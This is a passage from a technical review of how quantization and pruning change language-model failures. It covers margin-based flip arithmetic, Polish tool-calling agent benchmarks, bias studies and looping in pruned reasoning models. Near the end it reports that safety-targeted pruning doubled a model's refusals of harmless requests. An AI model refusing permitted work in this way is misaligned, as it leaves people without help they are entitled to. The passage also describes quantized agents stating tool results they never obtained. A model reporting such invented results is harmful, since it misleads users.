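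Repair worked at 4 bits but not at 2. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits and the rest at 4 recovered 68% of the lost facts, and amplifying the output of the most confident layer raised this to 75%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the repair, because the researchers chose facts that the model got wrong under one specific quantization, and AWQ without repair already recovers 28% of them. At 2 bits, protecting the sensitive layers failed, and so did adding a low-rank correction to the weights.

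### Three agents at the edge of collapse

The same drop appears in agents. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* introduces PolAgentBench, a set of 67 tasks in which the user writes in Polish and the agent has five weather tools. The paper tests three models in GGUF formats from 8 bits down to 2: Bielik-11B; Bielik-Minitron-7B, a pruned and distilled version of it; and PLLuM-8B, a Polish model based on Llama. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

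| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.746 | 0.537 | 0.716 | 0.045 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.522 | 0.507 | 0.463 | 0.149 |
| PLLuM-8B | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.015 |

All three curves drop when precision goes from 3 to 2 bits, although their scores at 8 bits differ by a factor of four. Above 3 bits, no curve falls steadily. The 11B model's dip at 4 bits is not statistically significant after removing repeated tasks and correcting for multiple comparisons, and its cause is unknown. Each score comes from a single greedy run. When sampled at temperature 0.7 instead, the 8-bit 11B model solved 8, 49 and 48 tasks in three runs.

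At 2 bits, the 11B model failed 51 of the 54 tasks it had solved at 8 bits and solved no new ones. In 37 of its 64 failures, it answered at the first step, in the correct format, without calling a tool. All but one of those answers stated a temperature, a forecast or a sent alert that no tool had produced. Eighteen followed the pattern of an example sentence about the weather in Kraków that was in the prompt, and 15 of those kept the example's temperature of 7.5°C.

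*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* reports that the 11B model failed 13 tasks at 8 bits, with a median of six steps per failure. At most six of those failures can therefore have ended at the first step because the model skipped the lookup. That error rose from at most 9% of tasks at 8 bits to 55% at lower precision. It may not be entirely new, because the 8-bit model also failed a task designed to catch made-up tool results. But the model used to solve most of the tasks in which it now skips the lookup, so quantization has changed more than a few close decisions.

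The other two models failed differently. The 7B typically went on for four steps before failing, and 38 of its 57 failures included a final answer. PLLuM made the same kinds of mistake at 2 bits as at 8, wrong values and wrong sequences of calls, but stopped solving the few tasks it had been solving. The original model's errors would have been a fair guide to behaviour at 2 bits for PLLuM, but a poor one for the 11B.

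### Three bits is the doubtful case

Inside Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit weights look more like 4-bit than 2-bit ones. With AWQ, for example, the correct answer still emerges in the later layers, and attention still goes to roughly the right tokens. The test scores are less reassuring:

| Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 57% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
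| MMLU (exam questions with four options) | 63% | 61% | 49% | 24% |

A worked solution needs many correct tokens in a row, so damage too small to stop a model recalling a single fact can still ruin a solution. A model can lose most of its mathematical ability while its internal computation is still recognisably that of the original model.

Among the Polish agents, the 7B made one of its existing errors less often at 3 bits than at 8 bits, although it solved about as many tasks (31 versus 30). On the 25 tasks that check arithmetic, counting every tag that a failure carries, errors in the call format fell from 19 of 21 failures at 8 bits to 5 of 20 at 3 bits. Signs of "tool fixation" were common at both precisions, appearing in 20 failures at 8 bits and 18 at 3 bits. The published labels are misleading here because the sorting rules check for format errors before fixation. They show format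 errors falling from 16 to 5 and fixation rising from 1 to 11, as if fixation were a new failure.

The 11B model did better at 3 bits than at 8 on one group of tasks, ten arithmetic problems that each required a single tool call. It solved one at 8 bits, none at 4 and all ten at 3. Five of its 8-bit answers were the same wrong number, 59, which it never gave at 3 bits. This may be luck, since each setting had only one greedy run, but if quantization only amplified existing failures, we would expect more of these errors at 3 bits.

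The claim that quantization only amplifies existing failures therefore describes one model's tool calls at 4 bits well, but even at that precision other errors stay level or decline. At 3 bits, whether the claim holds depends on the model and the task. At 2 bits, it fails for models of 7 to 11 billion weights with GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's own quantizer. Zhou and colleagues caution that the boundary depends on whether the model's components still work, not strictly on bit-width. The same applies to pruning and low-rank compression, where a mild setting may resemble 4-bit quantization and a harsh one 2-bit.

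## Why would small weight errors amplify old failures, and does the reasoning carry over?

Jang and colleagues explain their result using the margin, the gap between the logit of the correct token and that of its strongest competitor. If compression changes the logits only slightly, it can reverse only close decisions, and the model probably got some decisions like these wrong before compression. They base their conjecture about the other compression methods on this explanation.

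### From weight errors to noise in the margin

The margin between the correct token $c$ and its strongest competitor $w$ is $m = z_c - z_w$. Under greedy decoding, the model is right when $m$ is positive. Compression changes the margin by $\eta$, so the compressed model makes an error when $m + \eta < 0$.

*QuantiBias* (2026), a study of social bias in quantized models, derives $\eta$ from the weight error. For small enough changes, the margin is roughly linear in the weights:

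$$\eta \approx \sum_{ij} \frac{\partial m}{\partial W_{ij}} \, \Delta W_{ij}$$

Each term is the error in one weight multiplied by the margin's sensitivity to that weight. If the errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the sensitivities, $\eta$ averages zero too. A sum of so many small independent terms also comes close to a normal distribution, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to the rounding step. Each bit removed doubles the step and therefore doubles $\sigma$. The probability of a flip is then

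$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A decision with a margin of half a $\sigma$ flips 31% of the time, one with a margin of 2$\sigma$ flips 2.3% of the time, and one with a margin of 6$\sigma$ about once in a billion.

Compression happens once, and afterwards the same input gives the same noise $\eta$ every time. The averages in this argument are therefore over many different decisions, not over repeated attempts at one. If an agent faces nearly the same choice hundreds of times, such as whether to check the customer's phone itself, $\eta$ could have the same sign almost every time and so would not average out.

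### Flips and added errors peak in different places

For the change in the probability of an error, Jang and colleagues give the formula

$$\Delta p(m) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[f\left(\frac{m+\eta}{\tau}\right)\right] - f\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right), \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{x}}$$

Here $f$ is the softmax probability of the wrong token when only two tokens compete, and $\tau$ is a temperature-like scale. They describe the change as greatest when the margin $m$ is near zero and close to zero when $m$ is large, whether positive or negative.

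That description fits flips better than it fits added errors. Suppose the noise is symmetric, so that $\eta$ and $-\eta$ are equally likely. Since $f(x) + f(-x) = 1$, a decision at $m = 0$ has a 50% chance of error before compression and the same chance on average afterwards, so $\Delta p(0) = 0$. Noise raises the chance of error at a positive margin $m$ and lowers it by the same amount at $-m$, because it also turns wrong decisions into right ones.

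The agents in the study decoded greedily, which corresponds to letting $\tau$ shrink to zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the formula then gives:

| Margin before compression | Chance of a flip | Change in chance of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| +1 | 2.3% | +2.3 |
| +0.25 | 31% | +31 |
| Just above 0 | 50% | +50 |
| Just below 0 | 50% | −50 |
| −0.25 | 31% | −31 |
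| −1 | 2.3% | −2.3 |

So flips are most common at zero, but the error count rises only if more of the close calls were right than wrong.

In an example with 1,000 decisions, the original model gets 900 right by a margin of 3, 80 right by 0.25 and 20 wrong by 0.25. After compression, the 900 are still right, but about 24.7 of the 80 become wrong and about 6.2 of the 20 become right. Errors nearly double, from 20 to about 38.5. If the 100 close calls had been split evenly between right and wrong, about 15 would have flipped in each direction and the number of errors would have stayed at 50.

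A second model might also make 20 errors, each by 0.25, but have only 20 narrow successes and get the other 960 right by 3. Compression would add 6.2 errors and remove 6.2, leaving the total at 20. Both models have a 2% error rate before compression, so it would be impossible to tell from that rate alone which one was at risk. This may be why the two Gemma models' error rates in telecom rose by very different amounts at 4 bits, despite being nearly equal at 16 bits.

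The arithmetic also implies that a model with 80 narrow successes and no narrow failures would go from no errors to about 25, which is a problem for the conjecture. Jang and colleagues treat an existing failure as a precondition for large damage, but the margin argument supports this only if margins for a given kind of decision spread smoothly across zero, so that a model with many narrow successes also has some narrow failures.

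The same 1,000 decisions show how the argument depends on bit width. In the table, the standard deviation is 0.5 at 4 bits and doubles with each bit removed.

| Bits | Noise (standard deviation) | Errors among the 100 close calls | Errors among the 900 wide-margin decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 44 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 47 | 60 |

This agrees with the agent results at 8 bits, where no significant damage appeared. At 2 bits, most errors come from decisions the original model got right by a wide margin. Real models do worse than this because the linear approximation also fails, as in the computation collapse that Zhou and colleagues found.

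### Why the new winner would be a familiar mistake

A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, not two. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) gives the exact condition. The top token $a$ stays on top if, for every other token $j$,

$$z_a - z_j > \Delta z_j - \Delta z_a$$

A flip usually puts the runner-up first, because it needs the smallest change to overtake the leader. If the runner-up is 0.25 behind the leader and the third token is 3 behind, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each gap will lift the runner-up past the leader 31% of the time and the third token almost never. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), which compares the outputs of models run at different numerical precisions, found a typical logit change of about 0.026, while the gap between the second and third tokens is typically well above 0.1.

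With larger noise, this protection disappears. If a hundred tokens each score 3 below the top token, noise with a standard deviation of 1 could move one of them above it in up to 13.5% of decisions. The chosen token could then be one that the original model would never have chosen.

Near-ties between the top tokens are common even in ordinary text. Quantizing the weights of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, changed the top token at 10.7% of positions in web text, 12.7% in Wikipedia articles and 8.3% in school mathematics. Many of those changes are probably harmless, since a sentence can often continue in several good ways.

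But a flip to the runner-up is an *old* failure only if the runner-up is a mistake that the model makes elsewhere. This is plausible in the telecom benchmark, where many tasks give the model the same opportunity to misuse the customer's tools. The margin argument doesn't guarantee it, though, because in a task with more varied decisions, each runner-up could be a different mistake.

### Do flips happen where the margins are small?

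The earliest evidence, from 2024, comes from multiple-choice questions and short problems. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes and found that accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They then added random normal noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B instead of quantizing them. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 flipped 8.2% of answers and moved accuracy from 49.4% to 49.0%. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 flipped 6.1% and moved accuracy from 53.2% to 53.5%. Answers can therefore flip while accuracy stays stable even without rounding, which supports the conjecture. However, the margin argument should work best for independent random noise, and the error from deleting a weight is not random noise.

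Dutta and colleagues also measured a version of the margin, the gap in probability between the best and second-best answer options. For the chat version of Llama-2-70B on the MMLU exam questions, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. When a wrong answer changes, it also has a better than one-in-three chance of becoming correct, because the model does not consider the three other options equally likely. Together, these two facts explain why gains and losses nearly cancel, even though the model starts with more right answers than wrong ones.

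Quantization changed probabilities by about the same amount for questions with small and large gaps, except where the gap was very large. The answers to the same small-gap questions also tended to flip under several quantization schemes. Both observations are consistent with noise that does not depend on the decision.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, looked at far more models. They compared ten models with 50 quantized versions, one at 8 bits and four at 4 bits for each, on 13 sets of questions about social groups. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall bias score. (That maximum comes from a set of conversations in which another model judged the replies, and on some of the datasets this judge reported too many changes.)

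The uncertainty scale runs from 0, where one option has all the probability, to 1, where all options are equally likely. Responses above 0.66 flipped 10–20% of the time, while those below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time on most datasets. Across the study, uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Quantization moved individual responses up or down the scale but left the overall distribution nearly the same, as noise with an average of zero would.

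To test whether uncertainty causes answers to flip, Hua and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to be more uncertain on a set of bias questions and another to be less uncertain. They then rounded both copies' weights to 4 bits. The more uncertain copy's answers flipped more often. In the abstract of their conference version, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, they call this causal evidence. They are more cautious in the full paper, because the extra training may have changed other things besides uncertainty, and they leave establishing the full causal link to future work.

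Averaged over the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, flips also made biased responses about short people 10.3% less common and biased responses about men 7% more common. The margin argument can explain this if most close calls about short people were biased before quantization and most of those about men were not. A systematic shift in the margins could also produce these figures.

### A test of the formula itself

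Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$ directly on reward models in *The Vulnerability Window*. A reward model scores answers, and developers use it to pick the better of two, so the margin is the difference between the two scores. Shewale et al. measured $\sigma$ on half of the comparisons and used it to predict the flips in the other half.

In all 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, at least 89% of flips were in decisions with a margin below 2$\sigma$. The formula got the order of magnitude right but overpredicted flips every time, typically by 20–45%, and the researchers have no explanation for the excess. The formula also explains why small models are more fragile. Under one 4-bit format, the share of decisions with margins below 2$\sigma$ fell from 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% in one with 8 billion, and the flip rate fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

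Their counts also support the point about lopsided close calls. The 0.6-billion-weight model was right in 87.5% of 2,985 comparisons. After simple 4-bit rounding, 258 right decisions became wrong and 110 wrong ones became right. Wrong decisions flipped at a higher rate, about 30% compared with about 10% for right ones, but there were seven times as many right decisions to begin with. Harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones in all 24 combinations in their main comparison, though in one case only by 60 to 59.

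The formula did worse on ordinary language models that compared two answers by outputting "A" or "B", which is closer to how an agent picks a tool. It underestimated the flips in two of six cases. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, because many flipped despite margins of 3 to 5$\sigma$, which normally distributed noise should almost never overcome. For such models, even 4-bit quantization can reverse decisions that were not especially close.

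### Nobody has measured the agents' margins

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not log token probabilities, so their support for the margin account is indirect. They did test one alternative, that quantization makes a model worse at following instructions as the conversation gets longer, which should concentrate the damage in late turns. For the dense Gemma model in telecom, they divided the rate of calls to missing tools at 4 bits by the rate at 16 bits, turn by turn. The ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 throughout. In the quarter with the longest contexts, the error rate fell from 34.5% to 27.2% at 16 bits and from 61.8% to 41.9% at 4 bits.

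This is evidence against a problem that grows with context length, but it doesn't distinguish noise that averages to zero from a constant bias towards calling the wrong tool, because either would raise errors at every turn.

The size of the increase is a reason to doubt the simplest version of the account. Symmetric noise can turn at most half of the narrow successes into failures. The Gemma model's error rate rose by 18.75 points, so if each call were a separate decision, at least 37.5% of all calls would have to have been narrow successes, which is a lot for a model that got four calls in five right. Part of the increase probably comes from repeated calls. A consistent shift in one direction could explain the rest with fewer narrow successes.

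Logging the probabilities of the top few tokens each time the agent chooses between a tool call and a message would largely settle whether the margin account is correct. If it is, the dense Gemma model at 16 bits should have many more narrow successes than the mixture-of-experts model, whose errors barely increased.

### Does the noise really average zero?

The usual reason for assuming that rounding errors average zero is Bennett's 1948 approximation, which *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses. The approximation requires the weights to be spread about evenly within each rounding interval. This is reasonable when there are many intervals, but there are 16 possible values at 4 bits and only four at 2 bits.

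Even errors that average to zero across the weights can push a layer's output in one direction. In the rounded example matrix from the start of this report, the first weight is 0.08 too large. If its input is usually about 1, that error alone will usually raise the output by about 0.08. The quantization paper *Radio* (2025) reports that the errors are "seldom zero-mean empirically" and bias the model's output. It proposes correcting each layer by the weight error times the average input.

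A small push has a large effect on close calls. In the example with 50 narrow successes and 50 narrow failures, zero-mean noise left the errors at 50. With the same spread, noise averaging −0.25 raises the errors to 67, and noise averaging +0.25 lowers them to 33. So a push could amplify an old error where the margin argument predicts no amplification, or make it rarer.

There is some evidence that quantization shrinks margins, the gaps between the top token and its strongest competitor. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined language models that fill in many masked tokens at once. Quantization shrank the margin to 0.74 of its original size, while the overall spread of the logits stayed the same. *HiFA4* (2026) quantized the attention computation to 4 bits and found smaller margins even on questions that every version answered correctly. Under greedy decoding,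 smaller margins alone don't change which token is chosen, but they allow noise to change more of the choices. With margins at 0.74 of their original size, the 20 errors in the first example would rise to 41 instead of 38.

In other compressed language models, Cheng and colleagues attribute only about 3% of the logit response to shrinkage, and they add that nobody has shown the rest to be random. Their results are still somewhat encouraging for the conjecture. When they estimated the change in loss from the change in logits in 339 cases of pruning and quantization, the accuracy depended on the size of the damage and not on the method. The typical error was below 5% for small damage and above 20% for larger damage. But this kind of approximation works for any sufficiently small change in the logits, random or not.

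Khan and Tiwari (2026) compare the methods more closely in *Sirius-Tiamat*. They compressed Laya, a model with 421 million weights that picks one of several named options. For each compression setting, they fitted a straight line from the original margins to the compressed ones and used it to predict the flip rate on other questions. The reasoning worked best for rounding, the method it was designed to explain, where the prediction was off by at most 1.1 percentage points. For deleted layers, removed parts of layers and zeroed weights, it was off by up to 9.0. The margins also shifted by an offset, which zero-mean noise would not cause. These results may not carry over to agents, because Laya is small and doesn't write text, and most of the test questions were synthetic.

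### What each method puts at risk

The conjecture needs four things to be true of the margin noise:

- It is small compared with most margins.
- It averages zero over the decisions that matter.
- It is unrelated to the content of the decision, so that no particular fact or skill takes most of the damage.
- The model still does the same computation, so that the original runner-up is still the main competitor.

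Quantization at 4 bits comes fairly close to meeting all four conditions, though it is unclear whether it meets the second. The other methods differ in which condition they are most likely to break.

Pruning individual weights threatens the third. Rounding can move a weight of 0.92 up or down, but deleting it always takes it to zero. If the deleted weights supported the right answer in some kind of decision, the margin shrinks in every decision of that kind. If the deleted weights are few and unimportant, these losses may be small and scattered enough to act like noise. Light pruning should therefore amplify old failures, while heavy pruning should create new ones. If a pruning method such as Wanda uses sample texts to judge which weights matter, new failures should appear first on material unlike those texts.

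Removing layers or neurons most directly threatens the fourth condition. The remaining layers receive unfamiliar inputs, so there is no reason for the old runner-up to stay the closest competitor. By this argument, failures should occur on decisions that the original model got right by a wide margin, and they may start suddenly once an essential layer is gone.

Low-rank compression removes the same directions from a matrix for every input, so it affects only the inputs that use those directions, though it can affect them badly. The damage should therefore cluster in particular facts or skills instead of spreading over all the close calls. If a rare skill depends mainly on the discarded directions, the model could fail at it for the first time.

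The argument from small weight errors doesn't apply to distillation, which trains a student model instead of slightly changing the teacher's weights. Training determines which way the student's decisions drift from the teacher's. Where the training text covers a kind of decision, the student should learn the teacher's margins, including those that lead to mistakes. On other kinds of decision, its failures should overlap with the teacher's no more than those of any other model of its size. Retraining after pruning raises the same issue on a smaller scale, because it moves margins in the direction the training data favour and can remove old failures as well as add new ones.

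## Does removing individual weights amplify old failures or create new ones?

Early evidence that pruning can concentrate its damage on a few cases came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing the weights gradually during training. With half the weights gone, average accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but in 170 classes the change differed significantly from the average (about 50 would pass that test by chance). The images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed were already hard for unpruned networks, which got 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. Many showed several objects or required a fine distinction, such as rock crab from fiddler crab. These look like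 the close calls of the margin argument, though pruning may not be responsible for most of them, because storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 barely reduced accuracy and still produced 2,019 such images, against 2,193 for 50% pruning.

### Questions whose right answer is "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal tracked how pruning changed three language models' answers to individual questions. The models were Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. They removed 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the weights in each model's layers, choosing them at random, by magnitude or with Wanda. The 12,148 questions concern age, gender identity, race, religion and social class. A question might mention an older and a younger job applicant and ask which one struggled with the software. The options are the two people and "unknown", which is always correct because no question gives enough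 information to choose either person. Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.3.

The table shows the share of stereotyped answers, averaged over the five topics, and the perplexity under Wanda.

| Model | Stereotyped, unpruned | At 50% | At 70% | Perplexity, unpruned | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.332 | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 |
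| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.519 | 0.405 | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.381 | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 |

Removing half of Mistral's weights raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, which many developers would accept, but nearly doubled its stereotyped answers. Gemma's perplexity rose by 47% and Phi's by 28%, yet their stereotyped answers hardly changed. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to whether pruning has made a model's answers more stereotyped.

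The next table shows the share of "unbiased" questions that received at least one stereotyped answer after Wanda pruning. A question counts as unbiased if none of the unpruned model's five sampled answers to it was stereotyped.

| Weights removed | Gemma-2-9B (11,564 questions) | Mistral-7B (8,632 questions) | Phi-3.5-mini (10,393 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
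| 50% | 1.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% |
| 70% | 58.8% | 55.0% | 47.8% |

### Guessing at 70%, a push at 50%

Gemma at 70% has stopped using the question and answers almost exactly as if it were guessing among the three options: 33.2% of its answers are stereotyped, 33.7% are "unknown" and 33.1% choose the other person. In the second table, 58.8% of the unbiased questions get at least one stereotyped answer in five draws, which also fits guessing. That share is between the 33% expected if Gemma guessed once per question and stuck to its guess and the 87% expected if it guessed afresh in each draw.

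At 70% pruning, the other two models are closer to guessing than their scores suggest. When Mistral named a person instead of answering "unknown", it picked the stereotyped one about 71% of the time before pruning and 55% of the time at 70% pruning. It nevertheless gives more stereotyped answers than before, because it answers "unknown" less than half as often.

Mistral at 50% pruning is different, because guessing can't produce its stereotyped-answer rate of 0.519. Rath and Maliakkal report that the share of "unknown" answers falls steadily with pruning and is still 26.5% at 70% pruning. At 50%, Mistral therefore named a person in at most 73.5% of its answers, and at least 71% of those were stereotyped. Pruning left its earlier preference for stereotyped answers fully intact and made it answer "unknown" less often.

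Noise that averages zero turns at most half of the narrowly correct answers into errors, so it could explain this 24-point rise only if Mistral had been narrowly right on about half of all the questions. Its answers before pruning show little sign of that. Only 3,516 questions drew any stereotyped answers, and about 96% of the answers to those questions were stereotyped, so the model nearly always gave the same answer all five times. A consistent shift away from "unknown" seems more likely.

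Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda pushes models toward stereotyped answers because it keeps the weights that matter on ordinary web text, and the weights that help a model recognise an unanswerable question may do little there. They didn't test this, and it can't fully explain the effect, because magnitude pruning uses no sample text and still raised Mistral's stereotyped share to 0.411 at 50% sparsity. A simple check would be to run Wanda with unanswerable questions among the sample texts.

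The changes in Phi with 50% of its weights removed look much more like noise. After pruning, it gave stereotyped answers to nearly 8% of the questions it had previously answered without bias. Its overall share of stereotyped answers still fell slightly, so it must have lost about as many as it gained.

### Are these new biases?

In the terms used for the tool-calling agents, the changed answers are an old failure spreading to questions where the model used to avoid it, though Rath and Maliakkal describe them as genuinely new biased behaviour. The unpruned Mistral already gave stereotyped answers on all five topics, from 18% of the time on race to 45% on age. At 50% pruning the rates range from 43% to 62%, with race still lowest and age still highest. The five rates before and after pruning have a correlation of 0.89.

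Nor does a clean record in five draws show that a question was safe. At a temperature of 0.3, a question on which "unknown" leads the stereotyped answer by one logit comes out clean 84% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model would give the stereotyped answer to that same question more than a quarter of the time. Luck in the draws is a smaller worry here, since the answers were so stable and so few questions changed at 10%. (The five random seeds were the same for every version of a model, which may hide some of the luck.)

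The paper also concludes that pruning poses a "categorically greater risk" than quantization, but the figures it compares measure different things. The 21% from the quantization study by Hua and colleagues is the share of all responses that flipped, in either direction. The paper's own 47–59% is the share of unbiased questions that got at least one stereotyped answer in five. The two studies also used different models and questions, and the 47–59% comes from 70% pruning, where one of the three models is just guessing. If Rath and Maliakkal had used their figures for 10% pruning, pruning would have looked much safer than quantization.

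However, the comparison favors pruning in one respect, because it doesn't hold model size equal. Removing scattered weights saved no storage in their tests, since standard file formats store the zeros. Even a format that used one bit per weight to mark the zeros would need 9 bits per weight at 50% pruning and 5.8 at 70%, both more than a 4-bit model needs. Matching the 4-bit model's size would therefore require pruning more than 70% of the weights. Pruning may well be riskier than quantization at the same size, but showing a categorical difference would require testing both methods on the same models and questions.

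### Where the lost answers go

Bias questions offer only two wrong answers, so open questions are a better place to look for new mistakes. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda. Before and after pruning, they asked the model the same questions in nine languages, both as open questions and with four options. For 28% of the questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model still picked the correct option but failed the open version.

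On those questions, the first token of the correct answer had dropped a few places, to a median rank of 3.5 out of a vocabulary of about 152,000. This somewhat understates the damage, because Wen and colleagues selected the questions on which the pruned model could still recognise the answer. Their sampling test avoids this problem by using a fixed set of questions. Accuracy under greedy decoding fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

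Some answers counted as lost after pruning are true but less detailed. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which counts as wrong.

These results fit the margin argument, in which pruning reverses close calls. If that argument is right, the new answer should also have been the original model's second choice, but ranks measured after pruning can't show that. The damage varied widely by language, with accuracy on open questions falling by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. In Swahili, the pruned model could still produce most of the missed answers. Ten samples recovered the correct answer to 59% of the questions it failed, and adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. In Bengali and Telugu, sampling recovered only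 12%, so more of those answers may be gone. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to pick the right option, which also suggests that the same pruning level can demote answers in one model and erase them in another.

### Reasoning models that can't stop

An old failure can get worse when a model writes long answers. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. They pruned mainly with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes. The table covers only mathematics problems that the unpruned model had solved.

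| Model | Weights removed | Still right | Never finished | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| | 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50% | 89.2% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| | 60% | 74.3% | 16.4% | 9.3% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 50% | 79.3% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| | 60% | 63.6% | 29.8% | 6.6% |

Almost all the extra failures between 50% and 60% sparsity are runs that hit the 16,384-token limit without giving a final answer. Wrong answers hardly increase, and some of them may be ordinary variation, since the models sampled at a temperature of 0.6. At 60%, 41% of the 7B model's unfinished runs already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through, but the model carried on, often in a loop.

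Unpruned models also repeat themselves, so looping is an old failure. Nguyen and colleagues started the 7B model from points where the reasoning already determined the answer and counted how often it repeated an earlier paragraph:

| | Unpruned | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a paragraph with new content | 2.6% | 4.3% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| Repeats after a repeated paragraph | 2.9% | 28.3% | 32.7% | 30.7% |

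The unpruned model's 2.9% is roughly one case in 35, but the true rate is still unlikely to exceed 13%. Pruning makes the model somewhat more likely to start repeating itself and about ten times as likely to continue once it has started. The 4-bit telecom agent's repeated calls may have had a similar cause.

At points where the unpruned model had moved on to a new paragraph, Nguyen and colleagues also compared the log-probability of that paragraph with that of repeating the last one, over 32 tokens. The difference is roughly the margin for this decision. On average, it favored the new paragraph by 15.3 in the unpruned 7B model, 11.9 at 50% pruning, 9.6 at 60% and 5.0 at 70%. Noise that averages zero would not have changed the average margin. So pruning does amplify an old failure here, as Jang and colleagues conjectured, but it does so by systematically shifting the margin toward repetition,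 which isn't the mechanism they proposed.

At 70% pruning, a different failure appears. The researchers gave each pruned model the original's complete reasoning and measured the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the original had stopped. On competition problems, this probability was 99.8% at 50% pruning, 95.7% at 60% and 3.6% at 70%. A small disturbance could not have caused that drop, because stopping there had been almost certain. The looping itself still seems to be the same fault at all three levels. The difference between the model's internal vectors when it finishes and when it loops points in nearly the same direction at each level, and adding that direction back while the model runs makes it finish more often and raises its accuracy.

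### Failures that become rarer

If pruning can shift a model's decisions in one direction, that shift should sometimes be an improvement. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found such a case in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*. They removed half the weights of five models with SparseGPT and Wanda, then checked the models' summaries for statements that the source document didn't support. On automatic measures, the pruned model did significantly better than the original in 284 of 300 comparisons.

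Human judges also found less unsupported content after pruning in one of the two models they checked. In 100 pairs of summaries from Llama-2-7B, the original model's summary had more unsupported content in 31 pairs, and the pruned model's had more in 14. For Mistral-7B the counts were 12 and 10, which is no real difference. Other errors increased with pruning. In the Llama pairs, the pruned model's summary left out more of the important information in 18 cases and the original's did in 5. The pruned model's summary was more repetitive in 9 cases, and the original's never was.

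Chrysostomou and colleagues attribute the drop in unsupported content to pruned models copying more from the source. Word overlap with the document rose at higher pruning levels, and unsupported content fell as overlap rose. Copying also accounts for some of the repetition, because the repetitive summaries came from documents that were themselves repetitive. Since more copying made unsupported content rarer and repetition more common, a total error count would have shown very little change.

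In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) pruned models specifically to reduce unsafe answers. They adapted Wanda's score to find weights that are much more active when a model writes harmful answers than when it writes safe ones, and used it to remove about 3% of all weights. Mistral-7B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but its rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and its general quality score dropped from 8.07 to 7.13. Removing 3% in a single uniform pass instead cut the quality score to 2.70.

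### How much pruning is too much?

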